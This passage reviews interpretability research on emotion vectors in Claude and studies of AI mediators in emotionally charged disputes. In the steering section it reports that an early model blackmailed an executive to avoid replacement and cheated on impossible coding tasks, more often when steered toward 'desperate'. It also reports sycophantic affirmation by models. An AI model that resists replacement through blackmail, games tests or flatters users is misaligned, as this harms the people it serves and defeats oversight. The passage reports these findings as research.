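The result, $v_e$, is the emotion vector. If activations consisted of only two numbers, and angry stories averaged (5, 2) while all stories averaged (3, 2), the vector for anger would be the difference, (2, 0). A new text counts as more "angry" the further its activations lie in that direction. The researchers also removed directions that varied a lot in unemotional conversations, since those probably reflect something other than emotion.

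The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. The "terrified" vector was more active when a user claimed to have taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol than when the user claimed to have taken 1,000 mg, though the two messages differed by only one digit.

Claude represents the emotion in a user's message separately from the emotion of its coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vector values at the end of the user's message with those just before the reply, using eight prompts in which the two emotions should differ. The correlation was only 0.11. The values just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

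In dialogues between two speakers, the researchers found one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever was speaking and another, nearly unrelated set for the other person's. The same two sets appeared when the speakers were generic characters and neither was an AI, so it would be misleading to call either set Claude's own emotions. In sentences about two people with different emotions, a later mention of either person reactivated that person's emotion. A model with this ability could track which disputant is angry, but this need not affect its proposal. Models recognized frustration in spoken questions, for example, and still answered about as well.

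The vectors mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than a lasting mood, so a buyer's outburst wouldn't necessarily alter the model's state for the rest of a mediation. The outburst could still affect later replies, because the model can draw on earlier messages each time it produces a word.

In one of the eight prompts, a user complained that Claude's last response had been "completely unhelpful." The "loving" vector rose before Claude's reply, which began by thanking the user for being direct. It also rose when users described losing a job or ignoring chest pains. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), gives the similar example of a user who writes that everything is terrible. An upset user therefore seems to prompt a caring reply rather than an angry one.

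### Changing the emotion directly

To find out whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it works:

$$a' = a + s\,N\,\frac{v_e}{\lVert v_e\rVert}$$

$N$ is the typical size of the activations, and $s$ is the strength of the push. At $s = 0.1$, the push is a tenth as large as a typical activation. A negative $s$ pushes the model away from the emotion.

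Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering Claude toward or away from particular emotions affected its sycophancy when users made very unlikely claims. Steering toward "loving," "happy" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Steering toward "angry," "desperate" or "afraid" also made it harsher, with mixed effects on sycophancy.

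In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With "loving" at +0.1, Claude described the paintings as "a profound gift of presence and love made visible." With "loving" at −0.1, it rejected the claim more bluntly than without steering.

Steering had large effects on other behavior too. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid replacement, an early version of the model did so 22% of the time without steering. Steering with "desperate" at +0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering with "calm" at +0.05 lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, the model's rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" at −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1.

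These results suggest how an upset disputant could influence a mediator. The disputant's message would activate the "loving" vector, which would make the model less willing to contradict him. Sofroniew and colleagues have evidence for each step, but they didn't test whether an angry message activates the vector enough to change an answer, let alone a settlement. They chose how strongly to steer the model, and a real message may have a much smaller effect. Weak and strong steering can also have different effects. Blackmail was most common when the model was steered with the "angry" vector at a strength of about +0.025, and it became less common with stronger steering.

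The rise in "loving" occurred with all eight prompts, including one about 3,000-year-old honey, so it was not specific to upset users either. If it rises equally for the calm seller and the furious buyer, it gives neither an advantage. Researchers could measure the difference between matched calm and angry messages, then steer the model by that amount to see whether the proposed refund changes.

Much of the emotional structure described in the study was already present in the base model, the version trained only to predict text, which fits the explanation based on human writing. Later training made Claude's responses more restrained, which complicates the idea that training for approval makes models eager to please. When told it was basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered, while the finished model disagreed and said the praise made it uncomfortable. The study covers one model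 from one company, and other developers' training may have the opposite effect.

Anthropic notes that none of this, including the discomfort Claude described, establishes that Claude feels anything. A vector can influence what a model writes even if the model experiences nothing, and sometimes the text shows no sign of it. When steering toward "desperate" made Claude cheat on the programming tasks, its reasoning could still read as calm and methodical. An AI mediator's even tone is therefore poor evidence that such vectors didn't affect its proposal.

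## Studies of AI mediators in heated disputes

As of October 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly made one party angry in front of an AI mediator and then measured what each side got. Several studies come close.

### Early tests on written disputes

One early use of language models in disputes was to remove anger from messages. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) presents a platform that detects inflammatory wording and offers the writer a calmer version generated by GPT-4. A human mediator can also request a draft message that encourages both sides to settle. If an angry buyer accepts the calmer wording, neither the seller nor a mediator who sees only the final text will read the insults.

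For *Robots in the Middle* (2024), Tan, Westermann and colleagues wrote 50 short disputes, some of them emotional, such as a complaint about a neighbour's dogs that escalated into threats. GPT-4o and human annotators each chose types of intervention and wrote messages to the parties. Evaluators, who did not know which responses were GPT-4o's, preferred its choice of intervention in 22 disputes and the human choice in 19. They rated its messages as good as the human ones or better in 84% of disputes overall, and in at least 80% on each separate criterion, including impartiality. None of the annotators or evaluators had experience as mediators.

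A message can seem impartial even if the model would have written a different one for a calmer party, or if it concedes something a party is entitled to. In one dispute, A asked B to delete a picture of A from social media, and B refused and made fun of A. The human annotator told B to delete it because keeping it was illegal. GPT-4o suggested that B post a picture that both of them found funny, and the evaluator preferred this suggestion. If A did have a right to have the picture removed, GPT-4o treated that right as negotiable.

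Hale, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI-Mediated Dispute Resolution* that GPT intervened more in disputes with high frustration. In the study, described more fully in *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (2026), GPT-4 read jersey disputes from the KODIS corpus one exchange at a time and rated from 1 to 10 how much each needed a mediator. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that ended in impasse and 3.2 in those that ended in agreement. Among disputes with the same outcome, ratings were 0.76 points higher for each standard deviation increase in frustration. GPT-4 had no access to the outcome or the participants' own reports of frustration.

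Those reports were averages over the buyer and the seller, so the result doesn't show whether one furious party is enough to make the mediator intervene, or which side the mediator's message would help.

In a second study, Hale and colleagues had novice human mediators handle 98 live disputes and asked GPT-4o when it would have intervened in each. For the half of mediators whose timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% of disputes ended in impasse, compared with 29% for the other half. This suggests that GPT-4o's timing is good, but the measure of closeness also depends on how heated the dispute was. If neither the mediator nor GPT-4o intervenes in a friendly dispute, the distance is zero, the best possible score. If GPT-4o would intervene after messages 3, 5 and 7 of a heated dispute and the mediator does so after messages 4, 6 and 8, the distance is 3. Some mediators may have resembled GPT-4o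 only because their disputes were easy. However, mediators who intervened for the same reasons as GPT-4o also had fewer impasses, and that comparison left out disputes with no intervention.

### Human sellers and an AI buyer

Hale and Gratch put an AI mediator into live disputes. They recruited 164 people to play the jersey seller, while GPT-4o always played the buyer. The disputes had an AI mediator (55), a human mediator (50) or no mediator (59). The human mediators were crowd workers without professional training.

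The AI mediator used two models. GPT-5 mini read each new message and rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10, and if the rating was above 7, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The instructions listed personal attacks and hostile language among the reasons to intervene. They also listed unreasonable demands by one party, so the mediator could intervene against an angry buyer who asked for a lot.

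A third model, GPT-4.1, estimated how much of each seller's message expressed anger, fear, sadness or other emotions. The combined share of these three negative emotions fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The share did not change significantly with a human mediator.

A mediator steps in when tempers are high, so tempers might cool afterward even if the mediator did nothing. To account for this, Hale and Gratch took the disputes that had no mediator and had GPT-5 mini mark where it would have intervened. Sellers did not calm down significantly at those points, which makes it more likely that the AI mediator's messages had an effect.

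The evidence about anger is weaker. GPT-4.1's labels for anger agreed moderately with people's ratings (a correlation of 0.58), but its labels for fear and sadness barely agreed (0.03 and 0.10). When the researchers analysed anger alone, the difference between the three conditions fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). They also measured only the seller's emotions. It remains unclear whether the mediator calmed the buyer, or whether a human buyer's anger can be calmed in the same way.

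Calmer sellers did not clearly settle more often. Disputes ended in impasse 47.3% of the time with the AI mediator, 58.0% with a human mediator and 54.2% with no mediator, and these differences could easily be due to chance. With so few disputes, the 95% confidence interval runs from an impasse rate about 30 percentage points lower with the AI mediator than with the human one to a rate 8 points higher.

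### What the points leave out

Hale and Gratch also asked whether the AI mediator helped the parties find trades that benefited both. They measured the room for such trades, called integrative potential, by comparing how the two sides divided their 100 points among the issues. If $X_b$ and $X_s$ are the lists of points for the buyer and the seller, the potential is

$$IP = 1 - \frac{X_b \cdot X_s}{\lVert X_b\rVert\,\lVert X_s\rVert}$$

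The potential is 0 when both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and it approaches 1 when they care about different ones. The average seller's weights give a potential of only about 0.08, because both sides put the refund first. If a seller gave 70 points to getting the buyer's review removed and 10 to each other issue, the potential would be about 0.59, because that seller could willingly pay a full refund to have the review removed.

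As integrative potential rose, sellers' scores improved more with the AI mediator than with human mediators (p = 0.04). The pattern was similar but not significant for buyers (p = 0.16) and borderline for joint points (p = 0.056). The AI mediator may have found more trades because it suggested them at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators.

These results can't show whether anger got the buyer a better outcome. The researchers chose an AI buyer because many human buyers in the earlier disputes never got angry, which left a mediator little to do. But they compared mediators and did not randomly assign sellers to a calm or an angry buyer, so even a large gain for the buyer under the AI mediator could have come from the mediator's skill at finding trades.

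Since walk-aways scored zero, a higher average score could also mean more agreements instead of better terms.

Joint points are a poor measure of favouritism, as the earlier example showed. The table extends that example to a case in which there is no refund, both sides withdraw their reviews and neither apologizes.

| Refund | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 69.2 | 85.2 |
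| Partial | 44.5 | 49.8 | 94.3 |
| Full | 73.0 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

If a mediator would otherwise propose a partial refund, yielding to an angry buyer raises joint points by 9, while yielding to an angry seller lowers them by 9. The favouritism is equally strong in both cases, but favouring the buyer looks like good mediation. The human mediators also had a reason to prefer yielding to the buyer, because their bonus depended on the share of the possible joint gain that the parties achieved.

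Anger could also reduce the chance of settling. About 53% of disputes with the AI mediator ended in agreement. At that rate, a buyer who gets a partial refund when the dispute settles averages 0.53 × 44.5, or about 23.5 points. If his anger gets him a full refund instead, he still comes out ahead as long as the chance of agreement stays above

$$\frac{0.527 \times 44.5}{73} \approx 32\%.$$

Average joint points start to fall sooner, once the chance of agreement drops below about 48%. Between 32% and 48%, the buyer gains from his anger even though the two sides together lose. Researchers who reported only joint points might then conclude that anger doesn't help the buyer.

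### Simulated tempers

The closest existing test of one angry party against a calm one uses simulated people. In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 disputes from real conflicts in areas such as healthcare, business and international relations. They kept only disputes that ended in impasse in three runs without a mediator. The model DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, and eight set-ups, one also using DeepSeek-V3.2, acted as mediators. In some versions, the researchers told each party to be either composed or emotionally reactive, so a pair could have zero, one or two reactive parties.

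They checked that these instructions worked by asking people which of two simulated parties was more reactive. People's answers matched the intended order 87% of the time.

The main score is the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

$$\text{Consensus gain} = \frac{S_{\text{med}} - S_{\text{unmed}}}{1 - S_{\text{unmed}}} \times 100$$

Here $S$ is the level of agreement at the end of a dispute, from 0 to 1, measured with and without a mediator. If the parties reach 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with help, the gain is 33. The best mediator, GPT-5.4 mini, had an average gain of 34.4 across all conditions. Every mediator did worse when both parties were reactive than in the standard version of the disputes, but several did about as well as usual when both were composed.

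Heated disputes therefore seem harder to mediate, at least in simulation. But the score measures only how far the parties converge, not whose terms they accept. A dispute would count as full agreement whether the seller gave in completely or the buyer dropped his claim. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025), an earlier, similar test, also tracks changes in consensus and how quickly a mediator responds.

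Yun and colleagues may already have much of the data needed to calculate what the reactive party got and what the composed one got. Each simulated party divides 100 points among the topics, each topic has a fixed set of options, and the scoring model records each party's position throughout the conversation. Researchers would still need some new runs, because each dispute has only one mixed version. If the landlord is the reactive party, for example, they would also have to run the dispute with a reactive tenant and a composed landlord.

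Even then, the reactive party might make different offers as well as sound angrier, which is the same problem as with the haggling agents. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* that an uncooperative style can greatly reduce agreement. They simulated mediation in 330 civil disputes from a Chinese court database. With no instructions about style, all parties accepted the final proposal in 82% of cases. This fell to 29% when one randomly chosen party used a "competing" style, putting its own interests first and cooperating little, and to 11% when every party did.

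The competing party might have won better terms in the cases that settled, but Chen and colleagues combined the parties' satisfaction scores and did not compare their terms. If the jersey buyer usually got a deal worth 44.5 points, and his chance of settling fell from 82% to 29%, he would need about 126 points per settlement to make up for the lost agreements, but the maximum is 100. When the researchers repeated the test with another model, GLM-4-Plus, the success rate fell less, from 71% to 42%. The buyer would then need about 75 points, slightly more than the full refund in the table gives him.

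These figures show what anger could cost if it came with a refusal to compromise, but not the cost of an angry tone alone.

### How anger could reach the settlement

Anger can affect whether the mediator speaks. With an intervention cutoff of 7, a calm demand for a refund might score 6 and pass without comment, while the same demand in capitals scores 8 and prompts GPT-5 to intervene. The angry buyer then gets more interventions, but counting them doesn't show whether they help him. He might benefit if the mediator responds to his outburst with a new offer, but it could hurt him if the mediator asks him to lower his demands.

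Anger could also change the proposal even if the mediator has no sympathy for the angry side. For example, a hypothetical mediator aims only for an agreement and proposes whichever refund both parties are most likely to accept. If the buyer's anger led it to predict that he was less likely to settle for half his money, it might propose a larger refund.

| Buyer's manner | Proposed refund | Buyer accepts | Seller accepts | Both accept |
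|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Partial | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| Calm | Full | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Furious | Partial | 40% | 80% | 32% |
| Furious | Full | 90% | 50% | 45% |

The mediator proposes a partial refund to the calm buyer and a full refund to the furious one. If its estimates are right, the buyer's average score rises from 25 points to 33, and the seller's falls from 28 to 14. The mediator followed the same rule in both cases and could honestly say that it favoured nobody. An AI mediator that often suggests terms, as GPT-5 did, has more chances to cause such a shift than one that mainly asks questions.

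*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents a system that talks privately with one party at a time before the mediation to prepare them to negotiate. One part of the system estimates the user's emotional state, priorities and willingness to cooperate, and another uses those estimates to choose what to say. The system then writes a report for the human mediator that includes emotional themes and recommended topics. Anger expressed in private could therefore affect the mediator's priorities before the other party has said anything.

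The system also tended to agree with people. In a study of 38 students preparing for a dispute with roommates, 36.6% of the AI's messages affirmed the user in some way, compared with 18.9% of messages from professional human mediators. Afterward, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a person rated them as less important (by 0.36). Bergen and Kraus interpret this as the AI making people more entrenched. The affirmation may not be the cause, since the two kinds of conversation probably differed in other ways. The study also didn't test anger, and the students never negotiated with their roommates.

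If affirmation hardens people's positions and angry people receive more of it, the angry party would enter mediation less willing to compromise. The AI's tendency to affirm seems fairly easy to change. When it was instructed to challenge vague answers and ask how realistic the user's hopes were, the affirmation rate in a second group of 22 students was 16.8%.

Finally, anger may make the other party concede without any help from the mediator. Anger also risks retaliation, but an AI mediator could reduce that risk. If it calms the seller but leaves the buyer just as angry, the seller no longer wants to retaliate but may still conclude that the buyer won't accept less than a full refund. The fall in sellers' negative emotion that Hale and Gratch measured could therefore make a buyer's anger more profitable.

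Calming the buyer should have the opposite effect. In the table, a mediator that calmed him before proposing anything would again estimate a 70% chance that he would accept a partial refund, and his advantage would disappear. This works only if the mediator doesn't calm him by giving him what he wants. In Hale and Gratch's experiment, a single AI message often did several things, such as acknowledging both sides' wishes and proposing two possible deals, so a drop in emotion afterward might come from the acknowledgement or from the proposed deals.

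Yun and colleagues found that mediators' messages had the most effect early in heated conversations, so mediators might do better to use their first messages to calm both parties and leave the settlement terms until later. Nobody seems to have tested whether this makes settlements depend less on tone.

### A matched test

To test whether expressing anger helps a party, researchers could start with a written dispute that is ready for a mediator to propose terms. They would prepare a calm and an angry version of each party's messages, with the same facts, offers and refusals in the same order and at about the same length. The angry version would add no threats. Raters would check that the anger is obvious and that the demands seem equally firm in both versions.

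These versions make four conditions, with anger from neither party, only the buyer, only the seller or both. Each dispute would also appear with the parties in both orders. Let $B$ be the buyer's points under the mediator's proposal and $S$ the seller's, with the buyer's manner written first and the seller's second. The average gain from being the only angry party is

$$G = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(B_{\text{angry, calm}} - B_{\text{calm, calm}}) + (S_{\text{calm, angry}} - S_{\text{calm, calm}})\big].$$

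The researchers should also report the two halves separately, along with any loss to the calm party. If the angry buyer gains 10 points because the mediator found a better trade, and the seller loses nothing, it would be odd to call that favouritism.

To separate sympathy for customers from the effect of anger, further disputes could swap the roles, so that a seller complains about an unpaid bill and a buyer rejects the claim. The test could also include anger directed at the mediator and, as a control, an unemotional personal remark.

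The number of disputes depends on how much the scores vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ points between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need roughly

$$n = \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

cases in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If $\sigma$ is 20, which is only an assumption, a 5-point difference requires 16 × 400 / 25 = 256 cases per group, or 1,024 for the four conditions. For the buyer in the example, 5 points correspond to about $6.60 of the $75 refund. With the 50 to 59 disputes per condition that Hale and Gratch had, the same assumption would let researchers reliably detect only differences of about 11 points.

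Researchers can give a model both versions of the same dispute without the first affecting its response to the second, so the test needs far fewer disputes. If the difference between the model's two proposals has a standard deviation of 12 points, about 46 disputes would be enough for each comparison. The researchers should also repeat each prompt several times.

Studying proposals alone would not show whether the other party would accept them, so a second stage would need live participants. As in the Amsterdam phone sale, a program would play the buyer and make a fixed series of offers, angrily to some human sellers and calmly to others. An AI mediator would try to bring the two sides to an agreement. The platform used by Hale and Gratch already has most of the parts needed.

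Because all the messages pass through software, the researchers could also control who reads the angry wording:

| Who reads the angry version | What a change in the settlement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Only the mediator | Anger affects the mediator's interventions or proposals |
| Only the seller | The seller yields to the anger or retaliates |
| Both | The combined effect, including any calming by the mediator |

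The mediator might tell the seller that the buyer is upset, so the researchers would have to check its messages for this.

The live stage would need more disputes than the first stage. If 53% of them settle for an average of 44.5 points, with a standard deviation of 20, and the rest score zero, the standard deviation over all disputes is about 27 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would then require about 450 sellers in each group. The researchers should also report the agreement rate and the terms of the agreements separately.
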